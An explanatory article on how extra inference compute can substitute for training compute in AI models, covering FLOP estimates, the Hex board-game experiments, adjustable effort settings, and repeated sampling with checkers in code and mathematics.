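# Trading training compute for inference compute: how a released AI model can be made more capable

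## Training compute, inference compute and what can change after release

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its performance on a task depends on how much computation its developer used to train it and how much its user devotes to each run. Within limits, more of one makes up for less of the other. A released model therefore has no single level of ability. People with the right access can train it further, surround it with better software or let it compute for longer on each task, so a test from the day of release may understate what it can later do. This makes its risks harder to manage, because safety tests before release and legal limits on training are both based on the model at one point in time.

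### How developers build and run a model

A model consists mainly of numbers, called weights or parameters, each of which sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual rule of thumb for English is that a token is about three quarters of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports that 16.2 billion words of web text became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token.

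The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, divides development into stages, beginning with pre-training. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. Post-training then adjusts the same weights further, usually on far less material. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check.

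Inference means running the finished model with its weights fixed. The model takes in the text so far (its context), computes a prediction, adds one token and repeats. Reasoning models, which developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, repeat this loop many more times per question. Many products also wrap the model in a scaffold, which is software that prompts it, gives it tools such as a web browser, stores notes for it and runs it repeatedly until the task ends. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains in ability came largely from bigger models and more pre-training, but since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from computation during inference.

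### What training and running cost

Researchers count computation, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Training compute is the number of operations a developer performs once to produce the model's weights. Inference compute, which some sources call test-time compute, is the number performed each time the model runs.

Kaplan and colleagues derived approximations for both that remain standard. To produce one token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. Training needs this forward pass too, and then a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error and costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N operations per training token. With D training tokens:

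- training compute ≈ 6ND
- inference compute ≈ 2N per token

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 174.6 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 300 billion tokens (D). Training it took 6ND = 6 × (1.746 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3 × 10²³ operations. Generating one token takes 2N, or about 3 × 10¹¹ operations, so training took roughly a trillion times as many. Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, which means that training a model of any size takes as many operations as running it over three times its training tokens. Generating a 1,000-token answer with GPT-3 takes about a billionth as many operations as training it did.

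Both formulas leave out attention, the operation that compares each token with those already in the context. Attention typically added less than 10 per cent to the compute for GPT-3 and its smaller versions, so OpenAI ignored it. But the compute it needs grows with the context. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, it equals 2N once the context is twelve times as long as the model is wide, where width is the count of numbers that represent each token inside the network. For a model 10,000 wide, that is 120,000 tokens. Long automated tasks may approach or exceed that length, which is far more than a short chat uses.

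Many recent models also use only some of their weights for each token, a design called mixture of experts. For these models, N is the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) uses this count for Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Training it on 17 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting every parameter would give a figure thirty times higher.

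Post-training compute can be counted the same way. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 8N operations for each token that a model generates during reinforcement learning: 2N to generate the token and 6N to train on it. It adds another 2N if the developer compares the output with that of a fixed reference model.

### One run and a lifetime of runs

A single answer takes almost no compute compared with training, but a popular model gives a great many answers. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) define lifetime compute as the training compute, which is used once, plus inference compute proportional to Q, the total number of tokens the model generates over its lifetime. With the approximations above, this is 6ND + 2NQ, so inference uses more compute than training once Q exceeds 3D.

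*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, gives an example in which 300 million people each query a model once a day, at 1,000 tokens a query. The model processes about 110 trillion tokens in a year. It is the size of GPT-3, but its developer has trained it compute-optimally, with the balance of parameters and data that gives the best performance for the compute. That takes 3.5 trillion tokens, about 20 per parameter, so 3D is about 10 trillion. A year of use therefore takes roughly ten times as much compute as training, and use overtakes training after five weeks. GPT-3 itself was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, so the same year of use would take some 120 times its training compute.

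Developers respond to this by training small models for longer than would be optimal if only training compute counted, because every later run then takes less compute. Meta trained the smallest model in its Llama 3 family, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 tokens per parameter by Zhao and Ren's calculation. This replaces inference compute with training compute. The trade relevant to risk is the opposite one, in which someone takes a finished model and uses more compute on each run.

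### What can change after release

After a model is released, people can change its weights, change its scaffold, or leave both as they are and use more inference compute on each task. These options overlap, because a scaffold often works by running the model more.

Changing a released model's weights means post-training, which requires either the weights themselves or a fine-tuning service from the company that holds them. Some developers publish their models' weights, which makes the models open-weight, while others keep the weights and sell access over the internet. Post-training is a one-time cost. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published techniques and found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. Each token then costs the same as before, but each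 answer costs more if the new training makes answers longer, as reasoning training does.

Using a better scaffold usually requires only the ability to send the model text and read its replies, not access to its weights. The scaffold's effect on cost depends on how often it calls the model. Across the techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed, which include fine-tuning as well as scaffolds, the extra cost per use ranged from nothing to about a hundredfold.

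Extra compute per task can be used serially or in parallel. Serial compute goes into one longer attempt, in which later steps build on earlier ones. *Let Me Think!* (2025) lists several ways to lengthen a chain of thought: prompting the model to think step by step, replacing its stop signal with the word "Wait" so that it continues, or training it with reinforcement learning. The prompt works in any chat window. Replacing the stop signal requires control over how the model generates text, and reinforcement learning requires access to the weights.

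Anyone who can query the model can use inference compute in parallel by running many separate attempts at the same task and then selecting an answer. A vote among the attempts, or a checker such as a set of software tests, makes the selection. The total compute is the number of attempts times the compute needed to make and check one, plus a little for coordination.

| Change | Extra cost per use | Access to the weights |
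|---|---|---|
| Post-training | None per token; more if answers become longer | Needed, directly or through a fine-tuning service |
| New scaffold | From almost nothing to very large, depending on the number of calls | Usually not needed |
| One longer attempt (serial) | Grows with length, and faster than length in very long contexts | Not needed for prompting; needed for further training |
| Many attempts (parallel) | Multiplies with the number of attempts, plus checking | Not needed |

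*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) points out that one long attempt (serial scaling) uses more compute than several short ones (parallel scaling) with the same total number of tokens, because attention has to cover a longer context. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a single attempt of 100,000 tokens on a model with a width of 10,000 takes about 1.8 times the compute of a hundred attempts of 1,000 tokens each.

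Whether parallel or sequential compute helps more depends on the task. In the same paper, two reasoning models were more likely to reach a correct answer at least once through parallel attempts than through repeated self-revision with the same number of tokens. This result favours parallel attempts when a checker can recognise the right answer, but it is little evidence about models trained to use a long chain of thought well. Parallel attempts are also inefficient on problems the model hardly ever solves. If one attempt in a million succeeds, finding a success takes about a million attempts. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that once the easy problems have been solved, further progress has to come from more compute inside each attempt.

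### Exchange rate, span and compute-equivalent gain

Researchers can compare such methods by their exchange rate and their span. The exchange rate is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten, or OOM) of inference compute that replace one OOM of training compute at equal performance. The span is the range over which the two can be exchanged before adding more of one stops helping. Villalobos and Atkinson end the span where the rate becomes worse than six to one. Their rule of thumb is that a single technique saves about 1 OOM of either training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than 1 OOM of the other, though measured rates vary considerably by task.

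Suppose, for illustration, that the exchange rate is 1.5. A model trained with a tenth of GPT-3's compute could then match GPT-3 by using 10^1.5, or about 32, times as much compute per answer. The smaller training run saves 2.8 × 10²³ operations. If a GPT-3 answer takes 1,000 tokens, the extra inference cancels that saving after about 26 million answers, which the 300 million daily users in the earlier example would request in about two hours. For someone who wants only a thousand answers, the extra inference uses less than a twenty-thousandth of the compute saved in training. At this rate, the trade makes sense for a user with a few valuable tasks but not for a mass-market service.

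Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives a rule for developers from this trade-off. At an exchange rate of r, 1 per cent more training compute allows about r per cent less inference compute, so a developer minimises total compute for a given performance by using r times as much on training as on all inference over the model's life. With a rate of one, a developer that uses 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could move to 10 and 10, cutting its total from 101 to 20 with no loss of quality. The rule holds only inside the span and assumes that the developer can foresee demand. Still, it shows that a company with many customers has an incentive to build models that are cheap to run. Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that widely sold models would sit near the low end of inference compute, and that substantially more capable versions of the same models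 would exist but be priced too high for mass use.

Some improvements, such as a new tool or a short round of fine-tuning, add little or nothing to the compute needed for a run, so an exchange rate between training and inference compute cannot describe them. Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring these improvements by the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. To calculate it, researchers measure the score of a model trained with compute C, with and without the new method, and then estimate the training compute C′ the model would have needed to reach the higher score without the method. The gain is C′/C.

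Suppose that scores on some test rise 10 points with every tenfold increase in training compute, and that a new scaffold adds 8 points. The scaffold then raises the score as much as multiplying training compute by 10^(8/10), or about 6, would have done.

The answer depends heavily on the slope. If tenfold training compute added only 5 points, the same scaffold would have a gain of 10^1.6, or about 40. If it added 1 point, the gain would be a hundred million. A huge gain can therefore mean that the method is very good or merely that extra training hardly helps on that test, as Davidson and colleagues warn. The measure also doesn't work where a model without the scaffold could not attempt the task at all, and it leaves out the cost per use, which has to be reported alongside it. Even a sound estimate applies only to one test and one size of model. More training tends to improve a model on all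 kinds of tasks, whereas a calculator helps only with arithmetic.

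## Board games and language models: measuring how much inference replaces training

### Tree search in Hex

One of the cleanest measurements of the exchange rate between training and inference compute comes from the board game Hex. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained agents to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are simple and the board size is adjustable. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 × 9, so Jones could measure every agent against a fixed standard.

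The agents used AlphaZero, an algorithm that combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises it, the network takes in a board position and returns an estimate of its value together with a weighting of the available moves. The search builds a tree of positions:

1. Start at the current position and step forward through moves already explored, preferring those that have turned out well so far and those the network rates as promising.
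2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it as a new node and run the network on it.
3. Pass the network's estimate back along the path, so that every move leading there gets an updated average.
4. Repeat until the tree has the planned number of nodes, then play the move that the search favours.

Each node takes one run of the network, so the compute for a move is proportional to the number of nodes. During training, the agent plays against itself using the search, and the algorithm adjusts the network to imitate the search's stronger play. After training, anyone running the agent can make the search larger or smaller without changing the weights.

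Jones trained about 200 networks, from a single neuron up to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Pairs of agents played 1,024 matches, half with each colour. Jones used the results to calculate Elo ratings, the chess scale on which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. Perfect play was set at zero. Over the range where strength rose steadily, an agent with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the time.

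All the agents searched 64 nodes per move during training. To measure the trade-off, Jones took snapshots of agents trained on the 9 × 9 board and varied the search at play time from 1 node to 512. Each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in search, down to the minimum of one node. The exchange rate was therefore about 1.2 OOM of search per OOM of training. At that rate, going from 64 nodes to 512, which takes eight times the compute per move, improves play about as much as six times the training compute. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which re-analysed one of the agents, notes that all the variation in that agent's strength came from search at play time, because the training search was fixed at 64 nodes.

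Jones had not expected the two kinds of compute to substitute for each other so easily, because search uses so much less compute in absolute terms. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* puts one node at about 4.1 million operations, which makes a 512-node search about 2 billion. Training runs on the largest board took up to 10¹⁷ operations, nearly fifty million times as many. Jones suggested that so little search can replace training because search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve play across every position the agent might meet.

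*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found a similarly regular relation between training compute and strength in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. It also notes that a time limit on each move is a reason to prefer smaller networks than training alone would favour, because they take less compute to run.

### Five techniques compared in 2023

Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the Hex experiment for their 2023 report, and found that the exchange rate between training and search depends on how well the agent already plays. For weak agents, replacing one order of magnitude (OOM) of training took slightly more than 1.6 OOM of search. For strong agents, replacing 1.6 OOM of training took only 1.1 OOM of search, or about 0.7 OOM of search per OOM of training. Near perfect play, more training could no longer replace search. Larger networks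 alone could not get past about −500 Elo, where a player beats a perfect opponent roughly one time in nineteen, and improving beyond that required more search.

Their figure for weak play is higher than Jones's 1.2, perhaps partly because they isolated the effect of search. They fitted their curves only to agents with one fixed relation between network size and training, while Jones used whichever combination needed the least compute among all the snapshots.

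They then set search beside four other techniques, mostly using results that other researchers had published.

| Technique | Compute it saves | Largest span in training | Largest span in inference | Span as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a smaller model | Inference | 1.2 OOM | 0.7 OOM | Constant |
| Pruning | Inference | About 1 OOM | About 1 OOM | Widens slightly |
| Tree search | Training | 1.6 OOM | 1.6 OOM | Vanishes near perfect play |
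| Many samples, cheap to check | Training | 3 OOM | 6 OOM | Widens |
| Many samples, costly to check | Training | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM | Constant |
| Chain of thought | Training | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown |

By the scaling law Villalobos and Atkinson used, a developer that overtrains a small model, as Meta did with Llama 3, can cut the compute per token to a fifth (0.7 orders of magnitude), but needs about sixteen times the training compute (1.2 orders of magnitude) to keep performance the same. Pruning also shrinks the model. The developer trains it, deletes the 20 per cent of weights closest to zero, resets the rest to their starting values and trains again. About ten rounds leave a tenth of the weights and take about 4.5 times the original training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson had pruning data only from image models, and suspected the widening span was an artefact of overfitting.

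A developer makes both of those choices before release. Search and sampling can be added afterwards, so their rows matter most for how far a released model can improve. The largest figures are for sampling when answers are easy to check, for example with a set of software tests, but they are also the least certain. Villalobos and Atkinson got them by extending a fitted curve over twice the range of their data, and on an easier set of mathematics problems the gains from more samples stopped. The table has no figures for chain of thought because in 2023 a user either asked for it or did not, so there was no curve to fit. Chain of thought has since become the main way language models use extra inference compute, so the table records what researchers knew before reasoning models.

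Villalobos and Atkinson also described the curve that joins all combinations reaching the same score on a graph of training compute against inference compute. For overtraining, the curve is a rounded L. Along each arm, adding more of one kind of compute no longer makes up for less of the other. The two can be exchanged only in the bend between the arms, which stays the same width as models grow. Tree search and code generation with a limited number of submissions also produce rounded Ls, but their bends narrow to a corner as scores approach perfect. Code generation with unlimited submissions produced a curve closer to a hyperbola, on which more of either kind of compute always helps and the range over which they can be exchanged grows with scale. Given the mathematics results, Villalobos and Atkinson expected this curve to become an L too with enough samples.

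The gains from extra inference can shrink because of the test as well as the technique. An agent close to perfect play has little left to gain, and the same is true of a language model close to full marks on an easy benchmark, even if extra inference would still help it on harder tasks.

Each technique offers about 1 OOM, but the gains from different techniques don't always add up. In Hex, the combined span of overtraining and search was close to the sum of the two. Villalobos and Atkinson considered this a special case, because overtraining changes the size of the network and search changes how often it runs. Other pairs overlap more. Overtraining and pruning both cut parameters, so using one leaves less for the other to cut, and search and repeated sampling both run the network again. Combining more than two techniques would therefore usually add little, so they estimated a total of 2 to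 3 OOM, or 6 or more where answers are easy to check. In later work on the economics of AI, Epoch AI used an exchange rate of around 1, "though with substantial uncertainty", over a range of a few OOM.

### The argument that stronger versions exist

Villalobos and Atkinson's conclusion that widely sold models have stronger, costlier versions rests on four premises:

1. Within the span, more inference compute raises what a trained model can do.
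2. A developer that expects a very large number of runs does best to make each run cheap.
3. Companies that sell models to the public expect a very large number of runs, so the models they sell will sit near the low end of inference compute.
4. Search, sampling and chains of thought can be added to a finished model, and a model that a company serves cheaply is not yet using them to the full.

If all four hold, the developer of a widely served model, or a few customers with large budgets, could build the stronger version. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson thought extra inference might sometimes improve a model as much as two orders of magnitude more training compute, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They suggested that evaluators could use these versions to preview what would later be available to everyone, and that AI companies could use them to speed up their own research.

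The argument depends on why a run uses little compute, which can be because the network is small or because the answer is short. A short answer leaves room for a longer one, but a small, overtrained network may not gain as much from extra inference as a large one would. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examined this for repeated sampling. It gave every model the same inference budget, so smaller models could draw more samples. With a budget equal to one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model, a 7-billion-parameter model gets ten samples and a 1-billion-parameter model gets seventy. Under this rule, the best use of a training budget was a much smaller and more heavily overtrained model than the usual 20 tokens per parameter would suggest, and the result held after supervised fine-tuning.

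So a company that overtrains a model to reduce serving costs may also be producing a model that works well when given a lot of inference compute per question. The evidence is limited, though. Roberts and colleagues only trained models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they counted a question as solved if any sample was right, which assumes someone can recognise the right one.

### Adjustable effort in today's products

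Since 2023, AI companies have let customers choose how much inference compute to pay for. Anthropic's *Effort*, part of the documentation for its Claude models in late 2026, describes five settings from "low" to "max" that change how much a single model thinks, writes and uses tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the product page for its strongest model, also lists five settings, with prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for the earlier GPT-5.5, a model may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one problem, and the customer pays for them as output. At Astra's price, 500 such tokens cost 2.5 cents and 50,000 cost $2.50.

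The stronger, more expensive versions are therefore on general sale from the day of release. Villalobos and Atkinson wrongly forecast in 2023 that these versions would not be available at scale. Developers have much less reason to hold them back when they charge by the token, because the customer pays for the longer answer. The incentive to keep ordinary use cheap is still visible in the default settings, which are "medium" for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, for the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. The number of people who can use the top setting at once is also physically limited. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that a developer whose models need more inference compute per copy can serve fewer copies at the same time.

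The top setting's advantage seems to vary and is often small. Anthropic says that its Claude Fable 5.2 achieves most of the gain at "high", the middle of the five levels, and that "max" costs more than the level below it for an improvement that is often small. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which plots scores on a set of puzzle tests against cost, a model's score also typically levels off as its reasoning level rises.

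This weakens the claim that the unused versions are *substantially* more capable, but only for this way of using inference. An effort setting mainly controls how long a model works on one response, and Astra's responses stop at 128,000 tokens, or $6.40 at the listed price. Spending more on a task requires calling the model repeatedly, through a scaffold or by sampling many attempts, and the effort curves are little evidence of how much more capable this makes the model.

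The settings also complicate testing. Anthropic recommends "max" for measuring a model's maximum capability, so a safety test at the default may understate what customers can already buy. Claude Opus 5 defaults to "high" and Opus 5.5 to "medium", so a tester who doesn't change the setting runs the newer model one level lower. The same level can also produce different amounts of thinking in different models, as it does in Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. A test result therefore needs to include the number of tokens used as well as the name of the setting.

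### Token counts on language benchmarks

Public benchmark runs now often include token counts, so researchers can try to estimate how much inference compute replaces training compute in language models. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) did this in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to see whether extra inference could undermine legal limits on training compute. He took the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's published runs on four tests, grouped the models by estimated training compute and tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

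On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations scored 70 per cent using 111,300 tokens. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score. Ruiloba Portilla reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference for 1 OOM of training, but his token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is 1.2 OOM. A difference of 1.4 OOM would be a factor of 25. On a test of reasoning over long documents, he found a gap of about 1 OOM.

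Even the corrected figure is a ratio of tokens, and a token from a smaller model takes less compute. If both groups of models had the same number of training tokens per parameter, training compute would grow with the square of model size, and the models with a tenth of the training compute would be about 3.2 times smaller. Fourteen times as many tokens would then take only about 4.5 times as much compute, an exchange rate of roughly 0.7. This number is only an illustration, because real models vary in their training tokens per parameter and long answers need extra compute for attention. But when the less-trained model is also smaller, counting tokens makes inference look like a worse substitute for training than it is.

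A bigger problem is that the models were not matched. Each group contains the ten models that scored best, so the groups can differ in developer, release date and post-training as well as in training compute. Training compute is only an estimate for most closed models, and Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the errors are large enough to affect the ratio. The factor of 14 comes from one score on one benchmark, so its closeness to Jones's 15 is weak support for either figure.

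Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens, on all four tests and for models from every half-year of releases. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and the token count at which scores peaked generally rose over time. The gain per added token showed no consistent trend. Because each curve connects scores from different models, a plateau may only mean that the models that write the most are not the best ones. ARC Prize's curves, which follow a single model, are better evidence that longer reasoning has diminishing returns. Ruiloba Portilla's data also leave out repeated sampling.

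His comparison of two models that OpenAI released on the same day avoids most of these problems. Training gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much compute as training gpt-oss-20b. Both are mixture-of-experts models, with 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion active parameters, so each token from the larger model takes only about 1.4 times as much compute. This makes token counts a fair proxy for inference compute. The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but how much extra tokens helped each model depended on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests models as customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more.

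Each of these slopes comes from only two effort settings, so 5.15 is a rough figure. The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on the harder benchmarks, though not in strict order of difficulty. On those benchmarks, longer answers helped most in models that had already had more training, so they are a poor replacement for training.

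## Many attempts and a checker: repeated sampling in code and mathematics

The simplest way to use more inference compute on a finished model is to have it make many separate attempts at a task, then keep an answer that passes a check. This requires only a model that picks its words partly at random, so that the attempts differ, and a checker, which can be anything that judges whether an answer is right.

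### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of k attempts is right, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. With 300 attempts, it is 95 per cent. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so solving this task takes about a hundred times as much compute as one attempt.

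By the same formula, a few failed attempts in a safety test are only weak evidence that a model will keep failing. If ten attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If 100 attempts all fail, it could still be as high as about 3 per cent, and at that rate someone who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

For any one task, pass@k stays close to zero until k approaches 1/p and then climbs quickly. The average over a benchmark rises much more gradually, because its tasks have very different values of p. Take four tasks with success rates of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent:

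| Attempts per task | Average pass@k |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts brings roughly one more task within reach. After k attempts, the unsolved tasks are mostly those with a success rate per attempt below 1/k, so the growth of the average success rate depends on how many very hard tasks there are. In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, Levi (2026) uses a simplified model to show that if the share of tasks with a success rate below t is proportional to t^β, the share still unsolved after k attempts follows a power law, falling as k^−β. With β = 0.5, a hundred times as many attempts leave a tenth as many tasks unsolved.

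### From AlphaCode to Large Language Monkeys

DeepMind used this method on a large scale in AlphaCode, a system for programming contests that it announced in February 2022. AlphaCode generated millions of candidate programs for every problem, according to *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), but could submit only a few. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes how the system chose which to submit. It first ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement, which removed about 99 per cent of them. Thousands could still remain, many of them the same solution written differently. To avoid submitting duplicates, the system used a second model to generate more test inputs, then grouped programs that gave the same outputs. On about 10 per cent of problems, no candidate passed even the example tests.

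In simulations of ten recent contests on the website Codeforces, AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3 per cent, roughly the level of an average participant. The limit on submissions made extra samples less useful. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that, under such a limit, AlphaCode needed 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute to make up for 1 order of magnitude less training compute.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested repeated sampling on ordinary models and a wider range of tasks. They drew 10,000 answers for each problem in two sets of mathematics word problems (GSM8K and MATH), a set of formal proofs and a set of contest programming problems (CodeContests). They also made up to 250 attempts at each of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Lite. To estimate pass@k, they counted how many of their samples were right and calculated the chance that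 a random selection of k would include a right one. If one of ten samples is right, half of all possible selections of five contain it. The formula above, with p = 10 per cent, gives only 41 per cent, because that method underestimates pass@k when samples are few.

On SWE-bench Lite, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of the problems with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time, which combined two stronger models, solved 43 per cent with one attempt. Brown and colleagues report a price of 0.72 cents per attempt, or $1.80 for 250 attempts at one problem. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved more problems than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same scaffold, and cost less than a third as much. DeepSeek had released the model less than two months before the paper appeared.

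Smaller models often gained by larger factors. Gemma-2B went from 0.02 to 7.1 per cent on CodeContests with 10,000 samples, and Pythia-160M went from 0.27 to 57 per cent on MATH. The MATH figure probably overstates Pythia's ability, because an answer counts as correct if the final result matches, and some of thousands of attempts may match by luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought behind correct GSM8K answers and found more than 90 per cent of them valid, but these came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a far more capable model. None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, so sampling did not make up for missing training there.

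Within a family of models, the curves of pass@k against the logarithm of k had similar shapes and differed mainly in their horizontal position. A smaller model therefore needed a roughly constant multiple of a larger model's samples to solve the same share of problems. With equal inference compute, the better model depended on the task. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model solved more than the 70-billion-parameter one on the word problems and formal proofs, but the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests.

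### Dividing a fixed budget by difficulty

Brown and colleagues gave every problem the same number of independent attempts. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked how to make better use of a limited amount of inference compute. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S\* on 500 competition problems from MATH and sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. They also trained a version of the model to revise its earlier answers and a separate grader to score each step of a solution.

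On easy problems, one long series of revisions worked best for a given budget, since the first answer was usually nearly right. On harder problems, a mixture of revisions and fresh starts worked better. By choosing the mixture separately for each difficulty level, Snell and colleagues matched or beat plain parallel sampling with about a quarter of the compute, for example 64 answers instead of 256. About 38 per cent of correct answers became wrong at the next revision, so the grader or a vote still had to pick an answer from the series.

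The fourfold saving excludes the compute used to find out how difficult each problem is. Sorting the problems by difficulty took 2,048 attempts at each one, eight times the largest search budget in the experiment. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a practical system could reuse some of those attempts as answers.

They then compared the smaller model with one about 14 times larger at equal total compute. Using the approximations from the first section, 6ND for training and 2N per generated token, the compute saved on training lets the smaller model generate 14 + 39 × (training tokens ÷ inference tokens) times as much text as the larger one. That is 404 times as much if the larger model generates a tenth as many tokens over its lifetime as it was trained on, but about 18 times as much if it generates ten times as many.

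Extra inference often beat more pre-training when expected use was light. With heavier use, it was still better on easy questions, but more pre-training was better on hard ones. On the hardest fifth of problems, no method of using inference compute made much progress. The comparison also favoured the smaller model, because the larger one answered once, with no extra inference. The gains came about 15 months after Google announced PaLM 2 and required further training for revision and grading, so someone who could only prompt the model could not get them.

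*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later found that the best way to use a budget depends on the grader as well as on the problem and the model, which makes the recipe less general. A grader trained on one model's answers is often inaccurate on another's. Snell and colleagues had already had to train their own grader because one trained on a public set of GPT-4 solutions was easy to fool with PaLM 2 solutions.

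### Why the checker sets the limit

A high pass@k is only useful to someone who can find the right attempt. Suppose a model is right 1 per cent of the time, and a checker passes every right answer but also 1 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the checker passes all 100 right answers and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about half of the answers that pass are right.

If a share p of a model's attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of these and a share f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is p / (p + f(1 − p)). This share does not depend on the number of attempts, so more attempts raise the chance that some answer passes, but not the chance that a passing answer is right. If f is 1 per cent, 92 per cent of accepted answers are right for a model with p = 10 per cent, but only 9 per cent for one with p = 0.1 per cent. For accepted answers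 to be 99 per cent reliable at p = 1 per cent, the checker could accept only about one wrong answer in 10,000.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect with two sets of simple programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each set has a short list of tests and a later, much more thorough one. They used the short list as the checker and the thorough list to find out whether the accepted programs worked. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the short list contained only whole numbers.

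Weaker models produced more of these false passes. For several of them, even the accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of samples could have closed the gap. The effect came mostly from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so it reflects the checker as much as the models. Better tests would raise the accuracy that repeated sampling can reach.

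False passes also became more common as the number of attempts grew. The model solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so later passes came mainly from hard tasks, where it was more often wrong. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty. With a penalty of 4, an accepted program is worth having only if it is right more than 80 per cent of the time. The best number of attempts was then five or fewer for all four models, even if compute was free. When the penalty was small, the best number was much higher for some model families. The useful number of samples can therefore differ widely between an attacker, who may lose little from each failed exploit, and a company shipping software, which may lose a great deal from each mistake.

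### Tests, proofs, votes and graders

When Brown and colleagues reached 56 per cent on SWE-bench Lite, the same tests picked the solutions and marked them, so a false pass would count as a success. The tests for 11.3 per cent of the problems also gave inconsistent results on the same program, although removing those problems changed little. On CodeContests, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected known correct solutions. Such rejections are less harmful than false passes, because the user can keep sampling until a right answer passes. Stroebl and colleagues point out that ready-made tests written by people are rare outside benchmarks, which is a bigger obstacle in practice.

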